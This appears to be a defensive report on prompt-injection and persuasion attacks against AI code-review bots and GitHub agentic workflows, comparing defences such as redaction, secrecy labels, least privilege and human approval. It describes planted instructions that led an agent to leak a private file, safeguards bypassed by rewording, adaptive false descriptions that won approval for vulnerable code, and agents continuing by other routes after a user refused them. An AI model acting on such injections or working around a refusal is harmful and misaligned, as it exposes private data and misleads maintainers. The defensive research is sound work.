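The researchers opened an issue containing planted instructions in a public repository. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment. The model's safeguards initially hindered the attack, but the researchers kept rewording the instructions until the agent complied. Both repositories belonged to Noma's test account, so the demonstration exposed no customer code.

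The attack stayed within the permissions that the workflow had given the agent. The agent read a file it was allowed to read and proposed a comment of an allowed type, without stealing a token or changing the repository's code. Limits on the type and number of writes therefore did not block the comment. Allowing fewer writes would not have helped either, because a single comment can hold a private document or hundreds of keys.

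Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub Agentic Workflows. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* puts more of the blame on a workflow with too many permissions and a safeguard that the researchers could bypass through wording. GitHub's architecture documentation supports that reading, since it says staged writes do not protect against credentials with excessive permissions. Levi's criticism also has some merit, because the framework let a maintainer combine read access to private repositories with the ability to post publicly, and relied on weaker checks to prevent a leak.

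Reports differ on GitHub's response. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not replied to questions from the technology news site The Register and had not added a documentation warning that Noma proposed. In *GitLost*, an article on the news site Forkast, Callahan (2026) writes that GitHub issued no advisory or public statement but did update its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration. GitHub may have made the change between the two reports. Callahan lists GitHub's advice as limiting tokens to one repository, restricting public writes, filtering authors and requiring human review, but he does not quote the new text, so his account is weak evidence of what GitHub now tells maintainers.

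Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes an attack of this kind on GitHub that came before GitLost. In 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used an issue in a public repository to make an agent reveal private information about its user. The agent connected to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server.

GitHub Next describes a way to stop an agent from leaking private data without having to recognise the injection. In addition to integrity levels, which record how far to trust an item, each resource has a secrecy label that records who may see it. An agent may write to a resource only if the resource's secrecy label includes everything in the agent's own label. An agent with a private repository's label therefore cannot post to a public issue. A small program outside the model compares the labels, so persuasive wording cannot change the result. The rule also prevents the agent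 from using private notes to answer a public question, even when the answer would reveal nothing confidential.

Maintainers can apply a simpler version of the same rule by hand. Everything the bot can read should already be open to everyone who can read its comments. In a public project, the bot should be able to read only public material and have no access to secrets. In a private repository, it should be able to read that repository and no others. An attacker who takes over the bot can then make it repeat only what its audience could already see.

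The rule limits disclosure, and staged writes limit what the attacker can change. Neither prevents an attacker from manipulating the bot's verdict, because the bot needs no more access to post a false review than an honest one.

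## Protecting the verdict from manipulation

Verdict manipulation needs its own defences because the bot misuses no tool or credential, and the only sign of an attack is that the review omits a finding it should have reported.

Suppose a pull request removes a permission check from a web application. The contributor can get it past the bot in three ways:

- plant a command that tells the bot to approve the change;
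- write a description that falsely claims another component already performs the check;
- wait for the bot to object, restore the check on the page it named and leave another page open.

Labels and instruction-hierarchy training are meant to stop planted commands, except those in an instruction file. They do less against a false description, because a model can treat the description purely as data and still be misled by it. An attacker can also revise the code, which requires no false text and so is not prompt injection. Defences that filter or isolate text cannot stop this, so the reviewer has to recognise that the new code is still vulnerable.

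### Descriptions refined against the bot's feedback

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested false descriptions on Claude Code and CodeRabbit in *When AI Agrees Too Much*. They undid the fixes for 33 known vulnerabilities in 20 open-source projects and submitted each reversal as a pull request to an isolated copy of the project. Claude Code reviewed 17 of these changes, using each project's own review prompt, and CodeRabbit reviewed 16. Both could search the project's history, which contained the original fix. Two researchers classified each review as an approval, a rejection or unclear, and used the more cautious label when they disagreed.

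When the description only named the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 pull requests and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16. Adding stock claims that vouched for the change, in eight combinations for each vulnerability, improved the attacker's result in only one of 264 attempts, and the bot rejected that pull request in all five repeat reviews. Claude Code even rejected one pull request with a misleading claim after approving it with a plain description.

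In the stronger attack, a language model argued for the change and used the bot's review to revise its argument after each rejection. The first version won approval in 15 of the 33 cases, and allowing up to ten revisions raised the total to 32. Each round cost less than $2. All 17 attacks on Claude Code succeeded within four revisions. Four of the 32 pull requests had also passed without an attack, so persuasion changed the result for 28 of the 29 that the bots had originally rejected.

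Luck explains little of this. When the researchers resubmitted the rejected plain versions ten times each, Claude Code approved 4% of the time and CodeRabbit 8%. They also took the 17 cases that had needed revision and generated ten new descriptions for each without using the bot's feedback. In seven of these cases, at least one description passed, but none of the approved versions passed all five repeat reviews. The refined descriptions were more reliable. Claude Code approved them in 76% of repeat reviews and CodeRabbit in 66%.

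An attacker can do all of this on a private copy of the bot, so the maintainers see one polished pull request and none of the failed attempts.

### How much redaction restores

The same study tested redaction, which removes the contributor's explanations before the bot reads the change. The researchers first emptied the description of each successful pull request. If the bot still did not reject it, they also removed the commit message and the code comments. In further tests, they removed the description and either the commit message or the code comments, but not both. The table shows how many pull requests each bot still failed to reject.

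| Text withheld from the bot | Claude Code (of 17) | CodeRabbit (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| Description, commit message and code comments | 1 | 3 |
| No attack, for comparison | 1 | 3 |

Emptying the description was enough to make the bots reject 16 of the 32 pull requests. They approved 13 and gave an unclear verdict on the other three. The defence worked better for Claude Code, which rejected 12 of 17, than for CodeRabbit, which rejected 4 of 15.

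Removing the commit message and comments as well led to 12 more rejections. The bots still approved four changes, the same four they had approved without an attack, so full redaction restored both bots' original performance. Claude Code approved one of the four, which restored a flaw that matters only in a setup the project advises against. CodeRabbit approved the other three because of a bug in its review process, and it rejected them in all five repeats once the researchers had emulated a fix.

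A project that uses CodeRabbit has to withhold all three kinds of text. Leaving in the commit message let one extra pull request through, and leaving in the comments let through a different one.

These results probably overstate how well redaction would work against a prepared attacker. The attack descriptions were refined against bots that read everything, but not against bots that redact. An attacker who practised on a redacting bot could move the argument into text that redaction leaves alone, such as documentation files or function names.

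### Defences against deceptive comments

Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, reject removing every comment as an unworkable defence, because earlier research found that comments help models detect vulnerabilities. They tested more selective defences on 125 pieces of C and C++ code, each containing a memory error. An attacking model added a comment falsely describing the code as safe, then revised the comment using the detector's explanations. This attack misled four vulnerability detectors in 91% to 100% of the cases they had previously caught. The detectors use small or older models, the most capable being GPT-4o, so current review bots may do better.

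The next table gives the attack success rate for each defence. In the first four rows, the attacker has five rounds to revise the attack against the defence.

| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Prompt says to distrust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Prompt says to judge the code first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100% |
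| Separate analysis of code without comments | 49.6% | 0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |
| Filter that removes unverifiable comments | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The prompt instructions made almost no difference to three of the four detectors. The models often cited the warning about comments and then accepted the comment's claim anyway.

Separate analysis uses one model call to examine the code without its comments, then passes the result to a second call that receives the comments as well. This stopped every attack on VulnLLM-R but few on VulTrial, in which several agents debate each finding and can overturn the earlier analysis. Separate analysis therefore works only if later steps cannot discard the first result.

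The filter uses another model to remove any comment that the visible code cannot confirm. It had the best results but faced an easier test, because the attacker had refined the comments against the detectors and could not adapt them to the filter. Like other screening models, the filter can also be attacked directly. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's figures measure how many attacks get past the filter, not how many useful comments it removes.

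A comment is much less effective if the attacker does not adapt it. In the same tests, one fixed reassuring comment misled the detectors in only 3% to 17% of cases. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) cites a study by Thornton in which comments defending the code had no significant overall effect across eight models, although they caused 28 individual misses.

### Claims the bot cannot check

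*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tests which false descriptions work best. Eight models reviewed 1,062 pull requests that undid old security fixes and carried misleading descriptions of 15 kinds. Each pull request got one review, and the review prompt did not mention security. The benchmark includes only pull requests that at least one of two weaker models had approved in a preliminary test, so its success rates apply to difficult cases.

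Claims that the bot could check against the diff, such as a mention of tests that the change did not contain, often failed. Claims it could not check, such as an earlier approval, were more effective. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 still rejected roughly 70% or more of the pull requests under every kind of description, while weaker models' rejection rates fell below 40% under the most effective ones. When a claimed approval got a change past GLM-5, the model rejected the same code more than 80% of the time under other descriptions. It could evidently find fault with the code but accepted it anyway when the description claimed prior approval.

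Melo and colleagues recommend that a bot first list the claims in a pull request and then check each one against the code, the tests and the project's history, though they did not test any defence. Ordinary software could do part of this work, such as looking up whether a cited approval exists and whether a maintainer gave it. If nobody can confirm a claim, the bot can show it to the maintainer as unverified and leave it out of its security judgement.

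### What redaction costs

Honest contributors use the pull request description to explain what a change is for. If a change raises a time limit from 30 to 120 seconds, the code alone does not show whether that is a sensible fix or a mistake. Without the description, a bot cannot check that the change does what the contributor intended, and it may raise questions the contributor has already answered. A bot that cannot see code comments also cannot report outdated ones.

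Alexopoulos and colleagues did not measure how redaction affects honest reviews, but a preliminary experiment in their study suggests it might increase false alarms. They gave six models single files, some vulnerable and some already fixed, and varied what the prompt said about them. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 97.4% of the vulnerable files but correctly cleared only 4.3% of the fixed ones. When the prompt said that the file did not contain the vulnerability in question, the model flagged 75.5% of the vulnerable files and cleared 45.1% of the fixed ones. With this reassurance, the model missed more real flaws but raised fewer false alarms. The experiment put the reassurance in the prompt, so a contributor's description may have a smaller effect.

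Redaction can also hide evidence of an attack. Claude Code caught some of the stock claims because they contradicted the code, and a bot cannot detect such a contradiction if it doesn't see the description.

A project could avoid some of these losses by running two reviews. A security review would see only the code with comments removed, and a general review would see the whole pull request. The general review could add findings but not withdraw any from the security review, which would avoid the weakness that Wu and Nita-Rotaru found in VulTrial. The project would pay for a second review, and maintainers would have to dismiss some false alarms that the pull request's description could have explained. None of these studies tested this arrangement.

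Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest a more drastic short-term measure: stop running automated security reviews on pull requests from untrusted contributors, because the results may give maintainers false confidence. However, the project would then lose the bot's help with accidental flaws. Both bots rejected most of the vulnerable changes when nobody tried to persuade them, so a project may do better to keep the warnings and ignore the approvals.

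### Code revised to satisfy the reviewer

Redaction does not stop an attacker who changes the code itself. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, using 159 known vulnerabilities from 132 repositories. An attacking agent had five rounds to win approval. After each rejection, it fixed the problem the reviewer had named but kept the code exploitable in some other way.

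Each vulnerability came with a program that exploits it. An attack counted as successful only if the reviewer approved the code and an exploit still worked on the approved version. If a revision blocked the original exploit, an evaluating agent could adapt it, as long as the adapted version failed on the developers' genuine fix. That condition prevented the study from counting a real repair as an attack.

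Gong and colleagues also ran their own versions of the three text attacks from the earlier studies, against the same two reviewers.

| Attack | What the attacker could change | Success against Sonnet 5 | Success against GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code revision | Code | 33 (20.8%) | 25 (15.7%) |
| Refined description | Title and description | 13 (8.2%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| Five separate descriptions (SEVRA) | Title and description | 7 (4.4%) | 2 (1.3%) |
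| Refined comment (ALIBI) | One code comment | 2 (1.3%) | 2 (1.3%) |

Of the 33 successes against Sonnet 5, 23 followed at least one revision. The other ten were ordinary misses, in which the reviewer approved the first submission, with its neutral description and the original vulnerable code.

Text still helps an attacker who can also change the code. When the agent could revise the code, edit the description and reply to the reviewer, it succeeded in 70 cases (44.0%). It succeeded in 41 cases when it could revise the code and edit the description, and in 36 when it could revise the code and reply, but neither result differed significantly from code revision alone. Withholding the description and replies from the reviewer might therefore prevent some of the combined attacks, though Gong and colleagues did not test this.

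Detailed feedback from the reviewer also helps the attacker. Attacks against Sonnet 5 succeeded 33 times when the reviewer gave full explanations, 25 times when it gave only its verdict and the location of the problem, and 19 times when it gave only the verdict. Only the difference between full explanations and the verdict alone was statistically significant. Gong and colleagues recommend giving full feedback on ordinary problems but withholding locations and explanations once a security issue appears.

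Withholding feedback would make it harder for honest contributors to fix their mistakes. Gong and colleagues cite SWE-Review, a study in which coding agents fixed 21% of their rejected patches when they received an explanation and 8% when they received only a verdict. Withholding feedback also achieves little if an attacker can run a private copy of the bot with full explanations. It makes more sense for a hosted reviewer that outsiders cannot copy or sign up for. A maintainer could still send the explanation privately to a contributor they trust.

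### Stronger reviews and their price

Gong and colleagues then tested other reviewers on the 33 vulnerabilities that had got past Sonnet 5, again allowing the attacker five rounds. The costs are totals for all 33.

| Review strategy | Attacks caught | Review cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review with Sonnet 5 | 0, by selection | $12 |
| Ordinary review with a stronger model, Fable 5.1 | 18 | $96 |
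| Static analysis | 20 | $50 |
| Examining the whole change again each round | 22 | $53 |
| Root-cause check | 23 | $52 |
| Running a supplied exploit | 29 | $73 |

A root-cause check tests whether the revision prevents the underlying security violation, not just the problem raised in the last round. Static analysis uses a conventional program to look for suspicious code, and the reviewer may not approve the change until every confirmed warning is resolved. Each costs about $1.50 to $1.60 per pull request, versus about $0.36 for an ordinary review. The differences between 20, 22 and 23 catches are too small to show which strategy is best.

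The root-cause check can test for the wrong flaw. In one case, it looked for a different kind of vulnerability and approved code that an attacker could still crash. Even a reviewer that had the exploit missed four attacks, partly because its tests did not cover every way of triggering the flaw. Most projects could not use this strategy anyway, since they do not have an exploit for a vulnerability they have not discovered.

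Together, the other four strategies caught 30 of the 33 attacks. Running all four would cost about $7.60 per pull request, so a project might reserve them for changes to sensitive code, such as its login system.

The improvement over an ordinary review is probably smaller than these catches suggest. Gong and colleagues chose the 33 cases because Sonnet 5 had missed them, and did not run the ordinary review again. A model's output varies between runs, so a second ordinary review might have caught some too. They also did not test the stronger strategies on the 126 vulnerabilities that the ordinary review had kept out, where a different reviewer might have made new mistakes.

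To check for false alarms, the researchers ran all six strategies on the developers' genuine fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities. The reviewers approved the fixes in all 198 reviews. With only 33 fixes per strategy, however, each strategy's true rate of false rejections could still be as high as about 9%. All the fixes were finished security repairs, so the result may not hold for new features or half-finished work.

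### Why persuasion worked in one study and mostly failed in the other

Refined descriptions were approved in 97% of cases in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, but in only 8.2% and 1.3% in the tests by Gong and colleagues. The two studies differed in several ways.

| | Alexopoulos and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Claude Code with Claude 4.5 models; CodeRabbit | Claude Code with Sonnet 5; Codex with GPT-5.5 |
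| Review prompt | Each project's own settings | One prompt that requires checking every change and every earlier concern |
| Could the reviewer run code? | Claude Code could not; CodeRabbit ran searches | Yes |
| Attempts | Up to 11 reviews on a private copy | Up to five reviews in one pull request |
| Could the reviewer see earlier objections? | No | Yes |
| Text the attacker could change | Description, commit message and comments | Title and description |
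| Success | Researchers judged that the bot approved | Reviewer approved and an exploit worked |

The number of attempts cannot explain much of the difference for Claude Code, because all 17 attacks on it in the first study succeeded within five reviews. The stricter definition of success probably doesn't explain much either. Refining the description doesn't change the vulnerable code, so an exploit that worked before the review should still work after approval.

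Whether the reviewer can see its earlier objections probably matters more. In the second study, the reviewer could see that it had already objected to the same code, and it was instructed to confirm that the problem was fixed. In the first, it saw a polished argument with no record of previous rejections. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the bot can recreate the first situation even if the project's own bot keeps a full history.

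Running code also lets the reviewer test a false claim. Newer models may be harder to persuade too. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected most of the misleading pull requests in SEVRA-Bench without running any code, though those attackers had only one attempt. Attackers in the second study could not use commit messages or comments, both of which had helped to mislead CodeRabbit. The studies also used different attacking models, attacker instructions and vulnerabilities.

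All of these conditions changed at once, so the results do not show how much each one contributed. Researchers could separate some of the effects by repeating the refined attack on Sonnet 5 with and without code execution, and with and without the review history. Until then, it is unclear whether the lower rates apply to a bot that cannot run code. Removing a bot's shell may make it easier to persuade, although results from a separate test job can replace some of the evidence it loses.

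## Human confirmation: approval before running, acting or merging

Neither redaction nor a stronger reviewer catches every manipulated review, so many projects also rely on human approval. A person can approve the workflow before it starts, a particular action before the bot takes it, or the change before anyone merges it. At the first stage, they see only the contributor's pull request. At the second, they see what the bot proposes to do, such as posting a comment or running a command. At the third, they see the change together with the bot's review.

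The later the approval comes, the more harm may already have happened. The table shows what a person can still prevent by refusing.

| Harm | Refusing the run | Refusing an action | Refusing the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | Prevents it | Prevents it if the person spots the secret in what the bot wants to publish | Too late |
| Unauthorised actions | Prevents them | Prevents those that wait for approval | Prevents only changes that still need merging |
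| Verdict manipulation | Prevents it, since the bot gives no verdict | Rarely helps, since a false review looks like any other comment | Keeps the flaw out if the person finds it |
| Running up the bill | Prevents it | Mostly too late, since the model has done the work | Too late |

### Approving the run

Isbarov and colleagues argue that a maintainer's approval decides only whether the agent runs. Without approval, the agent cannot leak a key, write a false review or spend the project's money. But an approved run is as exposed as one that started automatically, because approval neither cleans the contribution nor restricts the agent. They therefore treat human approval as a different way of running the service and do not assign it an attack success rate.

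This is correct for any single run, but it leaves out how the maintainer decides. A maintainer who reads the title, the description and every changed file before approving would probably refuse a pull request that contained an obvious instruction to the bot, and would notice a new CLAUDE.md file. The runs they approve are therefore safer on average than runs that start automatically. Careful reading helps less against a false explanation, which only someone who knows the code is likely to doubt.

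Requiring approval before each run adds almost no protection if the maintainer approves by habit, because every hostile pull request still reaches the model, just later. It does limit costs a little, since an attacker cannot trigger dozens of runs while nobody is there to approve them. But it can also do harm if the project has given its bot wider permissions on the assumption that someone checks each run.

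Even a careful maintainer can miss injected instructions, because GitHub's rendered page may leave out text that the model receives. Isbarov and colleagues also cite the Rules File Backdoor, a 2025 attack by Karliner that disguises instructions in a coding assistant's configuration files so that human reviewers miss them. An agent with search tools may also read an old issue or comment that the maintainer never opened. A workflow can reduce this problem by building the prompt in a job without secrets and showing the maintainer the prompt's raw text before the agent starts.

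The time approval takes depends on how carefully the maintainer reads. Suppose a project receives 40 outside pull requests a day. At two minutes each, approving the runs takes 80 minutes a day. Two minutes is enough to read a description and skim the list of changed files, but not to read a large change. At ten minutes each, approval takes 6 hours and 40 minutes a day, and the maintainer has done part of the review that the bot was supposed to spare them. Maintainers of a project this busy will be tempted to approve runs unread or to exempt familiar contributors.

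### GitHub's approval rules and the trigger they miss

GitHub lets a public repository choose which outside contributors need approval before their pull requests can start a workflow:

- people who are new to GitHub and have never had a change merged into the repository;
- anyone who has never had a change merged into the repository, which is the default;
- everyone outside the repository and its organisation.

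A person with write access has to approve the run. GitHub checks both the pull request's author and the person who triggered the event.

The two narrower options stop applying to a contributor after one merged change. GitHub warns that a malicious user could avoid them by getting a typo fix accepted. A project using approval to stop prompt injection therefore needs the option that covers everyone.

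A larger gap is that workflows using `pull_request_target` always run, whatever the approval setting, because GitHub considers the base branch trusted. Review bots often use this trigger for forks, since the ordinary `pull_request` trigger withholds the model key. The approval rule therefore holds back runs that have no secrets but not the bots that have them. It would not have stopped the Gemini workflow in the GitInject tests, which ran under `pull_request_target`. GitHub says the rule is meant to limit unexpected use of its machines, so it was not designed to protect bots from prompt injection.

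This trigger is somewhat safer because the checkout component blocks attempts to copy a fork's code. GitHub planned to extend the block to all supported older versions on 16 July, and workflows that name only a major version should have received it automatically. But the pull request's title and description can still reach the model.

A maintainer who uses `pull_request_target` has to add a separate approval step. The bot can wait for a maintainer's comment, as OpenWrt's does. GitHub Agentic Workflows also has a `manual-approval` setting, which GitHub says holds a run until a person approves it under protection rules in the repository's settings.

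Such a gate should cover only what the maintainer has read. When GitHub (2021) introduced approval for outside contributors' runs, each approval covered only the current commit. A project that builds its own gate should likewise record the approved commit and check out exactly that one. Otherwise, the contributor can replace the code between the approval and the run. The title and description are not part of a commit, so the workflow should also save them at the moment of approval.

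The gate should also ignore approvals from automated accounts, or the bot may be able to approve its own next run. When GitHub automatically holds a suspicious run, it accepts approval only through an authenticated web session.

GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to inspect the changed files, especially any edits to workflows. That advice suits code that will run, but for a review bot, maintainers should check instruction files and the pull request description just as carefully. The description is not among the changed files. GitHub deletes runs that have waited for approval for more than 30 days, so a pull request that everyone ignores never gets its automated review.

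Waiting for approval also slows down legitimate work. GitHub treats its own Copilot coding agent as an outside contributor, so workflows on the agent's pull requests wait for a person to approve them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators remove this wait, because the wait delays test results. Before turning the setting on, a project with a review bot should consider that if Copilot wrote its change in response to a stranger's issue, the pull request may repeat the stranger's text, which the bot could then read.

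### Approving a proposed action

With staged writes, a program checks what the bot proposes, and a project can have a person check it too. In July, GitHub (2026) introduced a version of this for agents that label, assign and close issues. The agent rates its confidence in each change it suggests. GitHub applies high-confidence changes without approval and holds the others in a panel, with a reason for each, until someone accepts or declines them.

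The agent's confidence is a poor basis for choosing which actions need approval when an attacker may have influenced the agent. An injected instruction could lead it to rate a harmful change as high-confidence, and the change would then skip human review. Confidence also measures how likely the agent thinks a change is to be right, not how much damage a wrong one would do. GitHub's feature applies to issues, not pull requests, but anyone building a similar gate for a review bot should have ordinary software decide which actions need approval, based on the type of action. GitHub's panel also has a button that accepts every suggestion at once, which makes it easy to approve them without reading them.

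With some review bots, maintainers may approve an action without realising it. GitHub lets people apply Copilot's suggested changes with a few clicks, or hand a review comment to a coding agent that can commit a fix to the same pull request. Doing either approves an action based on text that the contributor may have influenced, so maintainers should read a suggested change as carefully as the contributor's own code.

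Refusing a request may not stop an agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, reports that agents look for another way to finish the task. One interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent continue by a different method and could not tell whether it still respected the intended limit. If a maintainer refuses a review bot's action, the workflow should end the run, because the bot may be following injected instructions.

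### How closely people read approval requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Most of the evidence for it comes from developers who use coding agents on their own machines, not from maintainers who supervise review bots.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so this rate does not prove carelessness. A more informative experiment planted dangerous commands among the routine ones. According to the software vendor Hyrax, which summarises Anthropic's figures on its blog, 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) caught the dangerous command. Auto mode's classifier, which reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands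 (89%).

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts. Fatigue could explain the decline, but not why they missed about five in six at the start. Asking less often might keep a reviewer's block rate closer to 17%, but that would still be a weak defence.

Anthropic published these results while making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers were paid participants, who may care less about the task than maintainers do about their own projects. The classifier's 89% also does not show how it would perform against an attacker who keeps rewriting an injection to get past it.

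Even people who read carefully may miss dangerous commands because the approval request contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about coding agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed actions to go ahead automatically. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a short command that starts a script looks routine, but approving it approves everything in the script.

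Hyrax adds that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. That may be right, though users might also reject a plan because they want something different. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of practitioners, offers some support for the fatigue explanation. It concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

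### Asking about every action or only irreversible ones

If approval requests tire reviewers, a bot that asks about every action could be less safe than one that asks selectively. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model in which each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, but it did not test the effect on people. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some altogether. It also hypothesises that people review requests less closely as the number of requests grows, but leaves this to later research.

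Continuing the hypothetical example, suppose the bot proposes five actions on each of the 40 pull requests.

| Policy | Requests a day | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 200 | 20 seconds | 67 minutes |
| Ask only about irreversible actions | 10 | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |

The selective policy gives the maintainer six times as long for each decision but takes less than a third of the total time. The maintainer may not use the two minutes per decision well.

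*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives reason for doubt. In its experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, while another had a model review the actions. The rest set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

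Standing rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but the participants who used them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than those who judged every action. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

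Fewer requests therefore did not lead to better decisions. The groups differed in more than the number of requests, so the experiment does not show that asking less often caused the difference. It also involved everyday tasks and no attacker. Still, it suggests that forbidding an action outright protects better than a request that someone will probably approve. For a review bot, this means removing a tool the bot does not need instead of asking a maintainer to approve each use.

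Deciding which actions are irreversible is also difficult. A maintainer can remove a wrong label or delete a false comment, but cannot undo a deployment that the label has already started or take back a key that someone has copied from the comment. Requiring approval for every comment would bring back many of the requests that the selective policy was meant to avoid. With least privilege in place, the bot can post comments without approval. Most of the other irreversible actions, such as publishing a package or moving a release to different code, are not needed for a review.

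### Approving the merge

Merge approval is the last chance to catch a flaw that the bot has missed or that an attacker has manipulated it into not reporting. Isbarov and colleagues point out that a bot without permission to merge can still post a misleading review. The protection that approval offers therefore depends on how the person uses the review.

GitHub's branch protection lets a project require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges a change into a branch. By default, Copilot code review leaves only a comment, which does not count towards that number. Administrators can now allow Copilot to give approvals that count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default and in public preview. Every Copilot review also assesses whether the change is ready to approve, but that assessment alone does not count towards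 the required number.

If a project requires one approval and lets Copilot give it, a change can meet the rule without a person's approval. GitHub cancels Copilot's approval when someone pushes new commits, which prevents a contributor from swapping the code after approval. Administrators can also limit which file paths Copilot may approve.

Copilot's handling of instruction files makes it riskier to count its approvals. GitHub says that Copilot code review reads files such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md from the branch with the proposed changes, so that people can test edits to them before merging. An outside contributor could therefore use one of these files to influence an approval that counts. GitInject found that such files could manipulate other review bots, but it did not test Copilot code review. A project that allows Copilot's approvals should exclude instruction files from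 the paths Copilot may approve, and require one more approval than before so that a person still has to give one.

A different setting controls whether bots that run in workflows can use the built-in repository token to create and approve pull requests. It is off by default for new repositories in personal accounts, while new repositories in an organisation inherit the organisation's choice. GitHub's security guide for Agentic Workflows states that GitHub Actions cannot approve or merge pull requests, but this setting can allow approval, so a maintainer who relies on the guide should check it.

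The setting covers only the built-in token, not the GitHub App that the Claude Code Action normally uses. In the Claude review workflow that Isbarov and colleagues tested, the tool list keeps the bot from approving pull requests. Maintainers who use CodeRabbit or another hosted app can open a harmless test pull request, let the bot review it and see whether GitHub counts an approval.

Requiring human approval protects less if reviewers stop looking closely. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews from public projects over seven months, by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by coding agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Their comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

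In the same repositories, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. The agents' changes did not get smaller either, so easier reviews are an unlikely explanation. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the evidence best, but they did not measure the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of their pull requests and would have found fewer problems to comment on.

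The study measures how people review code written by agents. It does not show how people review code after reading a bot's clean review, which is the situation that matters for verdict manipulation. The reviewer might trust the bot and skip the security check, or might use the time saved to look for problems that bots tend to miss. Alexopoulos and colleagues warn of the first possibility but did not test it.

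A project can reduce the risk by having the maintainer record their own judgement of security-sensitive changes before opening the bot's review. This loses some of the time the bot would have saved. A large project could also measure how the bot's review affects human reviewers by hiding it from them on a random half of pull requests and comparing how many real flaws they find in each half.

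## The defences measured side by side

Success rates from separate studies cannot rank the defences, because each study used its own attacks, models and definition of success. GitInject, by Isbarov and colleagues, comes closest to a common test. It tested seven defence configurations against the same attacks in live GitHub workflows, and checked whether the bots could still do ordinary reviews.

### Nine attacks and five review tasks

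The experiment used nine of GitInject's eleven attacks, leaving out the two that arrive through an issue because the defences cover only the pull-request route. Four of the nine steal a credential, four manipulate the verdict and one runs up the owner's bill. Six (three thefts and three manipulations) use an instruction file, and the other three use the pull-request description. The five legitimate tasks are the ones described earlier, such as finding a vulnerability and spotting outdated documentation.

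The researchers ran each attack and task five times under every configuration, keeping its original workflow and model. They judged an attack by its original goal, such as a token appearing in a comment or a planted flaw missing from the review. All nine attacks succeeded without a defence, so each must have run on a model vulnerable to it. For example, the theft of a repository token through a description had worked only on GPT-4o mini. This makes the defences easier to compare, since nobody can mistake a model's refusal for the effect of a defence. However, fewer than nine attacks would succeed against an undefended bot with a more resistant model.

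The table shows how many attacks still succeeded and how many tasks the bots still completed.

| Configuration | Family | Credential theft (of 4) | Verdict manipulation (of 4) | Running up the bill (of 1) | All attacks (of 9) | Tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Checkout does not save the token | Least privilege | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
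| Tools restricted | Least privilege | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Markdown files removed | Content isolation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Author filter | Pre-screening | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Advisory-only permissions | Least privilege, with merging left to a person | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Token not saved, tools restricted, Markdown removed | Least privilege and content isolation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| The same three plus the author filter | Least privilege, content isolation and pre-screening | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

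### Why each defence stopped what it did

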